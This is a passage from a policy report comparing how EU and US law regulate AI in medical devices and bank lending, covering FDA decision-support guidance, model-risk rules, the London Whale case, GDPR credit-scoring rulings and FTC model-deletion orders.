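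As a compromise for the industry, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where makers may drop AI Act requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The overall level of protection may not fall. Under these conditions, makers could drop some duplicated risk and quality procedures, but the checks on fundamental rights should stay because device law has no equivalent.

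The amendment also widened the exemption for products already on the market. MDCG had read the law as applying to each individual product, so a copy sold after the start date would have to comply even if earlier copies did not. Now a single lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same type and model until the design changes significantly. If the start-up sells its first assistant in July 2028, a private clinic could buy an identical one in 2033 that never had to meet the high-risk requirements. Few AI products stay the same that long, which should limit the damage, but the rule gives makers a reason to put off improvements.

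### The proposed revision of the device regulations

MedTech Europe has turned its attention to another bill, a revision of the device regulations that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the bill would put some devices in lower classes, end fixed five-year recertification, create routes for breakthrough products and make assessors' timetables more predictable. It would also make device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The bill would in effect give the industry much of what it failed to get in May.

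The change of classes matters for AI even if devices stay under both laws. Software that dropped from Class IIa to Class I would no longer need an outside assessor, and so would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act unless its use was on the Act's own list.

The Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the position largely keeps the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, had warned against a "sector exit" from the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026). On the day of the committee vote, it again criticised exemptions from the AI Act and a reduction in independent checks. TÜV-Verband has a financial interest in these checks because its members sell them, as does MedTech Europe, whose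 members pay for them.

The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). It would then have to reach agreement with the Council, which defended parallel duties only seven months ago. A maker planning to sell an AI device in 2028 would be unwise to assume that only one law will apply.

### Decision support that Congress took out of device law

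In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals choose what to do, from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
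- It supports a health professional's decisions, or makes recommendations about them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

EU law has no general exclusion of this kind. A program that recommends an antibiotic dose for a particular patient and shows its reasoning might need review by a notified body in the EU but no review in the United States.

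The FDA has loosened its interpretation of these conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, thought the 2022 guidance was stricter than the statute. The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026. Previously, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

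The start-up could claim that its assistant meets the first three conditions, since it works from typed complaints and advises a nurse. The fourth condition, independent review, is harder to meet. If a nurse handles 80 patients in a shift and needs three minutes to check each ranking, checking takes four hours. The FDA regards urgent use as a reason to doubt that independent review is possible. Review is also difficult because the reasons a language model prints beside a ranking may not be what produced it.

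The fourth condition also concerns what the software makes possible, so a tool can meet it even if its users accept every suggestion. The product would lose the exclusion if the start-up changed it to advise patients directly to go home, because the exclusion covers only tools for professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing device policies apply to software for patients and caregivers.

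On the same day, the FDA revised its policy on *general wellness* products, which are low-risk, promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. A chatbot that coaches people to sleep better can fall under that policy, but one that claims to detect sleep apnoea cannot. The revision extended the policy to some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure for wellness purposes. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that both revisions allow more products onto the market without FDA review. A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

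The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that neither guidance mentions AI specifically. It also notes that the agency issued both without asking for public comment, which it calls unusual for changes of this size. Hospitals and patients therefore had no chance to say beforehand which tools they thought the FDA should check.

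### Updates that regulators approve in advance

If the assistant counts as a device in the United States, the start-up needs permission to sell it. Makers of most AI devices get permission by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining.

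Since December 2022, American law has allowed a maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test and release them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The start-up might promise to retrain the assistant every six months and to release a new version only if it catches at least 90% of sepsis cases in a test set.

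The reliability of that promise depends on the size of the test set. If the set contains 100 sepsis cases and the new version catches 90 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 83% and 94%, so an update that misses one septic patient in six could pass. With 1,000 cases and the same 90% result, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. The FDA therefore needs to examine the number of cases as closely as the pass mark.

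Such a plan also covers only the changes it describes. If the company behind the general-purpose model replaces it with a new version, the assistant may change more than it would after the start-up's own retraining. The start-up could plan for this by fixing the model version in its contract. Without such a clause, it may learn of the change from its customers.

The AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. MDCG considers that a change the assessor examined at the outset is neither a substantial modification under the AI Act nor a change to the certified device under device law. Makers who use this route will have to describe the permitted changes clearly in the technical file.

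### What the FDA leaves to the hospital

The FDA reviews what the maker submits. It does not approve how a particular hospital sets up the product, and Wireless Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) notes that the decision-support guidance does not regulate clinical practice. A hospital's settings can matter as much as the software. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that at the maker's recommended setting an alarm catches 18 of them and gives 150 false alerts. Nurses persuade the hospital to raise the threshold, which cuts false alerts to 40, but the alarm now catches only 12 cases. The hospital is still using the product that the FDA cleared, and the six additional missed cases may never be reported.

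Several other bodies cover part of this, but none routinely tests whether a tool is accurate on a hospital's own patients. Hospitals must report to the FDA and the maker any death that a device may have caused, and must report serious injuries to the maker, but staff first have to suspect the device. Since May 2025, a rule from the federal health department's civil rights office has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use traits such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, helped write voluntary guidance on AI in 2025 that includes local monitoring. Malpractice courts look at individual cases, usually years later.

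The health department's technology office (ONC) came closest to giving hospitals the information they would need to do that themselves. It certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals must use certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. A rule that ONC issued in December 2023 required developers of certified software to show users 31 items of information about any predictive tool they supplied, starting in January 2025. The items include the tool's purpose, training data, tested accuracy and measures of fairness. The rule is one of the few that apply to a tool in hospital use whether or not it is a medical device, and it covers tools that the FDA has never reviewed. But it sets no minimum accuracy, and it does not require an outside vendor such as the start-up to supply the same information for a tool that the hospital bought separately.

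In December 2025 ONC proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a deregulation package. Hospitals would then have to negotiate for the information, which a large university hospital could probably do but a small rural one probably couldn't. A hospital buying a tool now is safer asking for the figures in its contract than relying on the rule.

### What falls outside device review on both sides of the Atlantic

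Neither the EU's device assessors nor the FDA normally examine the following, although other rules may apply:

| Not normally reviewed | Other rules in the EU | Other rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A general chatbot that people ask for medical advice, if its maker claims no medical purpose | AI Act rules on models and disclosure; GDPR | Consumer protection and liability law |
| A low-risk wellness app that makes no claim about disease | GDPR; consumer law | Consumer protection law |
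| Software that orders a queue, without clinical assessment | AI Act from December 2027 for emergency triage | Mainly negligence and contract law |
| A hospital's choice of alarm threshold, wards and staff | For high-risk devices, AI Act duties from August 2028 to follow instructions and assign oversight | Civil rights rule on discrimination; malpractice law |
| Regular checks of accuracy on a hospital's own patients | For high-risk devices, a general duty to monitor from August 2028, with no set measure of accuracy | Voluntary accreditation guidance |
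| Tools from several makers that a hospital connects in a way none of them planned | For high-risk devices, makers must monitor interactions with other AI systems where relevant, from August 2028 | No specific federal rule for the hospital; malpractice law |

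## Model-risk rules in banking

Bank supervisors expect banks to do some of the checks that device regulators leave to hospitals. A bank that follows the American guidance on model risk tests a model on its own customers, keeps testing it after buying it, and checks how it interacts with the bank's other models. But the agencies wrote the guidance to protect banks, which limits what the checks can find.

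### How a bank checks a loan model

Suppose an American bank with $80 billion in assets makes personal loans of a few thousand dollars. Applicants upload their bank statements, and a document reader built on a language model works out their monthly income. A statistical model then estimates each applicant's chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance is above 8%.

For the statistical model, model-risk management works roughly like this:

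1. Inventory: the bank lists the model with enough information to understand its risks.
2. Development: the developers state the model's purpose, choose the data, and test the model on loans they did not use to build it, including loans from a later period.
3. Validation: people with the right expertise examine the model's reasoning, data and limits, normally before anyone uses it.
4. Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with results. If the model predicts 560 defaults among 14,000 loans and 900 borrowers default, the bank has to adjust or rebuild it.
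5. Monitoring: the bank watches for changes in its customers, its products or the economy that could make the model less accurate.

*Effective challenge*, which applies throughout, means criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get the model changed. An analyst who finds a fault but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

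### From the 2011 guidance to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the first full version of the model-risk guidance in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. Regulators expected banks to review every model at least once a year, and the guidance listed damage to a bank's reputation as a possible result of model risk.

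Banks complained about how supervisors used it. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, told the White House that agencies interpreted the guidance inconsistently and that the resulting uncertainty held back AI. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which has three limits on its scope:

- Size: the Federal Reserve expects it to be "most relevant to banking organizations with over $30 billion in total assets". It may also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does more than traditional community banking.
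- Force: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies keep their powers over unlawful or unsafe practices.
- Technology: generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance", because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls on them.

The guidance therefore covers the statistical model but not the document reader. Validation may still catch some of the document reader's mistakes, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as something to test. A careful validator of the statistical model would ask where the income figures come from.

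American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and that banks still have to govern it. The text supports this reading, but it gives banks a general duty and no instructions. Examiners also have less leverage because recent policies make it harder to criticise a bank formally. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

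### The missing request for information

When the agencies published SR 26-2, they promised a request for information, a formal call for public comment that often precedes new rules or guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future" and cover generative and agentic AI. The OCC repeated the promise in a report that May, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), and in June The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Five agencies had already asked the public about banks' use of AI in March 2021 (CFPB, *Agencies seek wide range of views*).

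Other supervisors have already issued material for examining banks' use of AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners (OCC, 2026, *Super Intelligence*). An executive order adopted "super intelligence" this autumn as the term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and document readers as well as more advanced systems.

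The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It suggests classifying a use by what happens if the system fails, so a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the effect on customers and whether a mistake can be reversed among the factors a bank may consider. Under this approach, a bank would have good reason to test the document reader closely. But the framework imposes no enforceable requirements and guides only the examiners of banks that the OCC supervises, so it narrows the scope gap for those banks without closing it.

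### A wrongly refused applicant

Suppose an applicant earns $1,400 a month from part-time work and receives $1,300 in disability benefits. The reader misclassifies the benefits as transfers between her own accounts and reports an income of $1,400. The statistical model then estimates her chance of default at 11%, instead of the 6% it would have estimated from her correct income, and the bank refuses the loan.

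If 1,000 of the bank's 20,000 applicants a year receive such benefits and the reader makes this mistake with 300 of them, perhaps 120 people lose a loan they should have got. At a profit of $400 a loan, the bank loses $48,000. Under SR 26-2, model risk means the bank's loss, and banks are expected to match their effort to a model's exposure and purpose. A bank with $80 billion in assets could reasonably treat a $48,000 loss as trivial.

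Outcomes analysis would probably miss the mistake as well, because it compares predicted and actual defaults only among people who got loans. If the model predicted 560 defaults and 550 happened, it would look accurate. The 120 people the bank refused never had the chance to repay, so they don't appear in the figures.

Outside the model-risk rules, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects loan applicants by barring lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, sex and income from public assistance. The official interpretation of its main regulation counts Social Security benefits as public assistance. A bank whose software mistakenly drops disability benefits from an applicant's income probably breaks this rule, though the bank might argue that a software error is not discrimination.

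The Act also requires an *adverse-action notice*. Within 30 days of a completed application, the bank must tell the refused applicant its decision and either give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The reason given might be "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". She could guess from this that something had gone wrong, but the bank need not tell her what income it used. If the refusal rested partly on a credit bureau's report, another law entitles her to a free copy, but that would not help because the error is in the bank's reading of her documents.

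This notice is the only step that informs someone with a reason to look for the mistake. It helps only if the applicant challenges the refusal instead of trying another lender. A bank that collected such challenges and passed them to the model's validators would find the fault sooner than one that handled them as separate complaints.

The division of work between agencies makes the fault harder to find from outside. At a bank with more than $10 billion in assets, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, while the bank's main supervisor looks at model risk. The OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models had an appendix that covered soundness and compliance together, but the OCC withdrew the guidance in April, on the day it issued SR 26-2.

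A less obvious bias would be even harder to pursue. If the reader made more mistakes on statements in Spanish, the bank would be applying the same process to everyone but with unequal results, which American lawyers call *disparate impact*. The OCC stopped examining banks for it in 2025, and the CFPB moved that November to remove it from the Act's regulation, so a refused applicant would depend more on state law or, for a mortgage, on the Fair Housing Act. Lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about their race or national origin, so a bank that wanted to test for the problem would have to estimate these from names and addresses.

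### The same loan under the AI Act

In the EU, this process would fall under the AI Act's credit-scoring category, which has no asset threshold and makes no exception for generative AI. If one vendor sold the reader and the statistical model together, both would probably belong to the same high-risk system. If the bank bought the reader separately, its maker might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks.

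From December 2027 the vendor would have to look for bias, which might reveal the misread benefits, and the refused applicant could ask for an explanation. The GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions might also apply to her, and the new Consumer Credit Directive gives her a right to human review.

Under the Act, a bank can meet most of its duty to have a quality-management system by following its existing internal governance rules, and national financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act for AI used in regulated financial services. This is more integrated than the American arrangement because the authority that examines a bank's soundness will also have the power to ask how its AI system treats applicants. The duties have not started, so it is unknown whether examiners trained to look for losses will use that power.

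### What the European and British authorities did

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, spent much of 2025 comparing the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025), the EBA found no significant contradictions and judged that the Act complements existing law. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) adds that the Act recognises some overlaps with financial law and provides targeted exceptions for them.

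This is good evidence that an EU bank can obey both sets of rules, but weaker evidence about the effects on loan applicants, because the EBA examined whether the laws were compatible and did not study refused loans. Banks' practice also lags behind the rules. The European Central Bank found only a few banks that had adapted their data management to AI models, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

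Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, has applied its own model-risk principles (SS1/23) since May 2024. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The British definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes models with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that summarises a file. Under the principles, adverse consequences include breaches of law as well as losses, so a discriminatory loan model creates model risk at a British bank even if it makes money.

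| | US guidance (SR 26-2) | UK principles (SS1/23) | EU AI Act, credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models to set capital requirements | Providers and deployers of any size |
| Language models | Outside | Inside if they meet the definition | Inside as part of a scoring system |
| Models bought from vendors | The bank validates them | The bank validates them | The vendor has a provider's duties, the bank a deployer's |
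| Harm to a refused applicant | Left to other law | Counts if it breaks the law | Covered by bias checks and a right to an explanation |
| Force | Not binding; no criticism for departing from it alone | Not a rule, but supervisors expect banks to follow it | Binding from December 2027 |

### Risks that add up across models

SR 26-2 calls for banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". The aggregate assessment includes interactions between models and reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods, so it bears directly on combination failures.

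To estimate its losses on loans, a bank multiplies the chance of default, the amount owed at default, and the share of that amount it will fail to recover. Often a different model supplies each number. Suppose each validator accepts errors of up to 10%, and all three models come out 10% too low. The estimate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the true figure. If the true loss is $100 million, the bank expects to lose about $73 million, although every model passed its own check. The two hiring tools that were fair separately and unfair together fail in a similar way, but in that case no rule required anyone to check their combined effect.

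The method is limited because each bank looks only at its own models, so ten banks could use the same faulty reader without any of them knowing. The assessment is also much weaker when a chain includes a language model, such as the reader, because the guidance does not count it as a "model". The OCC's November framework says that it implies no requirement to aggregate the risk from AI. The guidance asks for an aggregate view of only one of the two kinds of tool in the loan process.

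### Models that banks buy from vendors

The guidance also applies to models that a bank did not build. Vendors may refuse to share code, data or methods, but sound practice still includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and checking its results afterwards. The AI Act divides these duties between vendor and bank, whereas the guidance expects the bank to check the model however little the vendor reveals.

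A bank can test the document reader without seeing inside it by running statements with known incomes through it, but the result depends on which statements it chooses. In a random sample of 500, about 25 would include disability benefits, and the reader would get seven or eight of those wrong. That gives an accuracy of about 98.5%, which most banks would accept. A sample of 500 statements that all included benefits would show about 150 errors.

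In September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises member-owned credit unions, proposed new guidance on vendors and other third parties, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what vendors do on their behalf in regulated activities. But a bank could accept a young company that may not share some of the information it asks for, if other factors compensated, and could leave low-risk vendors off its inventory. Comments are open until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

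This is hard to reconcile with SR 26-2, under which the bank should learn how a vendor built its model. The case for flexibility is that strict demands would favour established suppliers over new ones, and established suppliers aren't always open either. According to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, the agencies complained that the companies running banks' core account systems sometimes offer little transparency.

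The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC have authority to examine certain companies that provide services to banks and to make them correct problems. *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the NCUA has no such authority. If the same vendor sold the document reader to a bank and a credit union, a bank supervisor might be able to inspect the vendor, while the NCUA could only question the credit union, which may know very little about the product. It is much less clear whether bank supervisors could examine the company that trained the language model inside the reader.

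In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Congress consider giving the NCUA this power. In a May 2025 review of AI in finance, GAO found that Congress still had not done so and that the NCUA's guidance on model risk lacked detail. The NCUA's chairman replied that more power over vendors might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions, according to The Credit Union Connection, which agreed with him. The cost may be real for small credit unions, since a vendor might drop them to avoid inspections, but a federal supervisor responsible for millions of people's savings and loans still cannot inspect the companies behind the software.

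### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The press called the trader the "London Whale" for the size of his positions. SR 11-7 had been in force since April 2011 and was meant for banks like JPMorgan, and the model involved was an ordinary statistical one.

That model calculated *value at risk*, here the loss that the portfolio should exceed on no more than about one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 the trading unit's figure was above its limit. The bank then adopted a new model, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million overnight and brought it back within the limit.

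The bank's own investigation found that staff ran the new model through a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. One formula was also wrong. To measure a rate's movement, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the right answer was 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The error halved every measured movement and made the portfolio look safer than it was.

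Nearly every step of model-risk management had been available to the bank. Its model review group approved the model after limited testing, on the understanding that the unit would automate it, but the unit never did. The traders wanted a lower number, and nobody with enough authority stopped the change. A Senate inquiry later found that the OCC had received routine reports that the unit had broken its limit and had not followed them up at the time. In 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

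Widening the scope of the guidance would not have helped, because it already covered the bank, the model and the risk. The bank breached sound practice and its supervisor missed the signs, so this was an enforcement failure. Because the bank itself bore the loss, its review group had more reason to catch the error than it would have had to look for applicants whom a loan model wrongly refused. One loss cannot show how often the guidance works, because bad models that validators stop before launch seldom become public.

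## What courts and regulators have decided

No court has ruled on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those duties have not taken effect. The useful decisions were made under older laws, chiefly the GDPR and the American ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In several cases, a judge or regulator had to decide whether a rule about data also covered a score or model made from that data.

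### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

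That last point mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to give OQ this information.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the credit agency's argument and held that a credit score is itself a decision under the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. On the score's effect, the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

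The judges also considered what would follow if the score were treated only as preparation for the lender's decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to give OQ the information she wanted, and the lender, which might have that duty, generally would not have the information. The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection". They closed this hand-over gap by placing the duty on SCHUFA, which held the information.

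The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless a contract requires it, a national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The judges left it to the German court to check whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough.

SCHUFA also argued that courts should check only whether the data protection authority had handled the complaint properly, but the judges held that courts must review the authority's decision in full. The ruling lets people like OQ, whose complaint the Hesse authority had rejected, challenge a regulator that will not act, if they can afford to sue.

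The phrase "draws strongly" leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two lenders. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while the other reads their documents and refuses 55. The score is probably a decision when the first lender uses it but may not be when the second does, and the agency might not know how either lender uses the score.

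The ruling also helps an applicant less when a bank runs a vendor's software on its own computers. The bank then calculates the score, and the vendor may never handle her data. Article 22 applies to the bank, which may still not know how the software weighs her income. The AI Act should help from December 2027, when vendors of credit-scoring systems will have to give banks information about how the systems work.

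### What an explanation has to contain

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a scoring company has to explain. That question arose in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by what is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic behind CK's credit score, and in October 2019 an Austrian court confirmed that the company had broken the GDPR. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it showed her suggested very good credit standing, which did little to explain the refusal. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, declined to, saying the company had already given enough information.

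CK went back to court, where an appointed expert listed the information she should receive, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the scores the same rule had produced for other people over a year. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people have a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right. It might be enough to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. The duty applies even when the company's method is complicated.

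This kind of explanation would have exposed the mistake in the American loan example, where software overlooked a woman's disability benefits. In the form the judges suggested, it would have put her estimated chance of default at 11% on the $1,400 monthly income the software counted, and at 6% on $2,700. She would have seen at once that $1,300 was missing. A bank can produce such figures for a language model too, by rerunning it with different inputs.

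Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret. The judges rejected that blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

These explanations describe one person's result. In the hiring example, where two tools were each fair but unfair in combination, every rejected applicant could receive an honest explanation from both vendors without learning that group A's pass rate was half of group B's.

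The Court has another Austrian case on the same article. Westphal (2025), in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring*, reported that a consumer group was challenging an online retailer's automated credit-risk scoring, which could affect the payment options that shops offer. The same firm may both score the customer and sell to her, so the case is more about how far the restriction extends than about who has to explain.

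### What the Irish regulator asked AI companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews five years of the DPC's work on AI. Most of that work happened outside formal investigations. Companies voluntarily show the DPC a product before they start processing people's data, and the DPC tells them what to change.

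Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the technologies included large language models, facial recognition, age checks, recommender systems and agents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A deputy commissioner told a conference that, by May 2026, AI made up 25% of the DPC's dealings with companies and other controllers, and generative AI accounted for 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*).

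Two subjects stood out in the AI work of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC): the use of legitimate interests as a legal basis for training, and the information that companies give people. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) says that transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, although most of the team's work on AI ended in recommendations. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate. For example, a firm that uses AI to catch fraud may fear that explaining the system would help fraudsters avoid it. The DPC said that companies have to inform people before processing their data, and that explaining it afterwards does not make up for failing to do so.

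Data protection regulators can also intervene in how models are trained. In a statement of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) described several companies that had planned to train models on private messages collected through AI agents. A user who connects an agent to an email account also exposes the messages of everyone who has written to that account, most of whom will not know. The DPC told the companies that such training breaches the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. Because the DPC acted before the training began, the messages did not have to be removed from a finished model, which is much harder.

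The regulator can also ask how a company balanced its interests against people's rights, whether it needed all the data, how it protected children, and whether users could object. It asked Meta, LinkedIn and OpenAI for items such as an impact assessment and a technical demonstration, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It has also opened a formal inquiry into the training of the chatbot Grok.

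Each of these questions has to start from personal data. The DPC could ask the company that made the triage assistant's model whether it trained on patients' messages. If the assistant ranked a dialect speaker too low, the DPC could ask the hospital whether that ranking was accurate and fair, since it is data about her. The DPC would find it much harder to use the GDPR to make the model company show that its model understands dialects, because a model's general skill with language is not data about anybody. The DPC will also have some functions under the AI Act, but in the summer of 2026 its supervision and enforcement powers still depended on further Irish legislation.

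Companies cannot treat talks with a regulator as approval. After LinkedIn changed its plans for training AI on users' posts, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* that it had neither approved the practice nor found it compliant. The DPC can therefore still investigate later, but a hospital or bank that buys the resulting product does not know whether the training was lawful.

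The review is good evidence that a data regulator can change AI products, but weaker evidence of how well people are protected, because the regulator is judging its own work and outsiders cannot see most of the recommendations or check whether companies followed them. The authority also took in more cases than it closed in 2025, receiving 16,160 of all kinds and concluding 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald. Its fines for the year came to about €531 million, of which €530 million was a single fine on TikTok, mainly over transfers of data to China.

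### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models. Its main statute prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention data or AI.

The best-known early case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition, used their photos to develop its own recognition technology, and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and any recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting only the photos would have let it keep the models.

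The FTC used the same remedy on others:

- Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, in 2019, when it was already bankrupt.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data without proper parental consent.
- The pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

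The Rite Aid order covered more than the source of the data. The FTC objected to how stores had used facial recognition and to the company's failure to test its accuracy, so it banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. One agency with a broadly worded statute could therefore deal with the data, the model and the use in a single case.

The FTC's broad authority generally does not cover banks or nonprofit organisations, which include most American hospitals. It could pursue the start-up that sold the triage assistant but not a nonprofit hospital that set it up badly. These orders came mostly from settlements, so they did not test whether a court would force an unwilling company to destroy a valuable model.

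Deletion suits a small model built from a known set of photos, but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose 1 million words of unlawfully collected text went into a model trained on 10 trillion words. An order covering any model built "in whole or in part" from that text would require deleting the entire model, even though the text was only a ten-millionth of its training data. If 500 products ran on the model, the order would also shut down hospitals' and charities' tools whose makers had done nothing wrong. A regulator would probably accept a smaller remedy, such as filtering the model's output or leaving the text out of the next version.

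FTC orders of this kind normally last twenty years, so Everalbum's runs until 2041. It is less clear whether the agency will issue many new ones. In December 2024 it was still demanding that location-data brokers delete old records and products derived from them. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr order had not required the deletion of a model. The FTC's legal power to order such deletion has not changed, but a commission that withdraws restrictions on AI companies seems less likely to use it.

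### The cases that never reach a court

Both rulings on credit scores took years, and neither ended the dispute:

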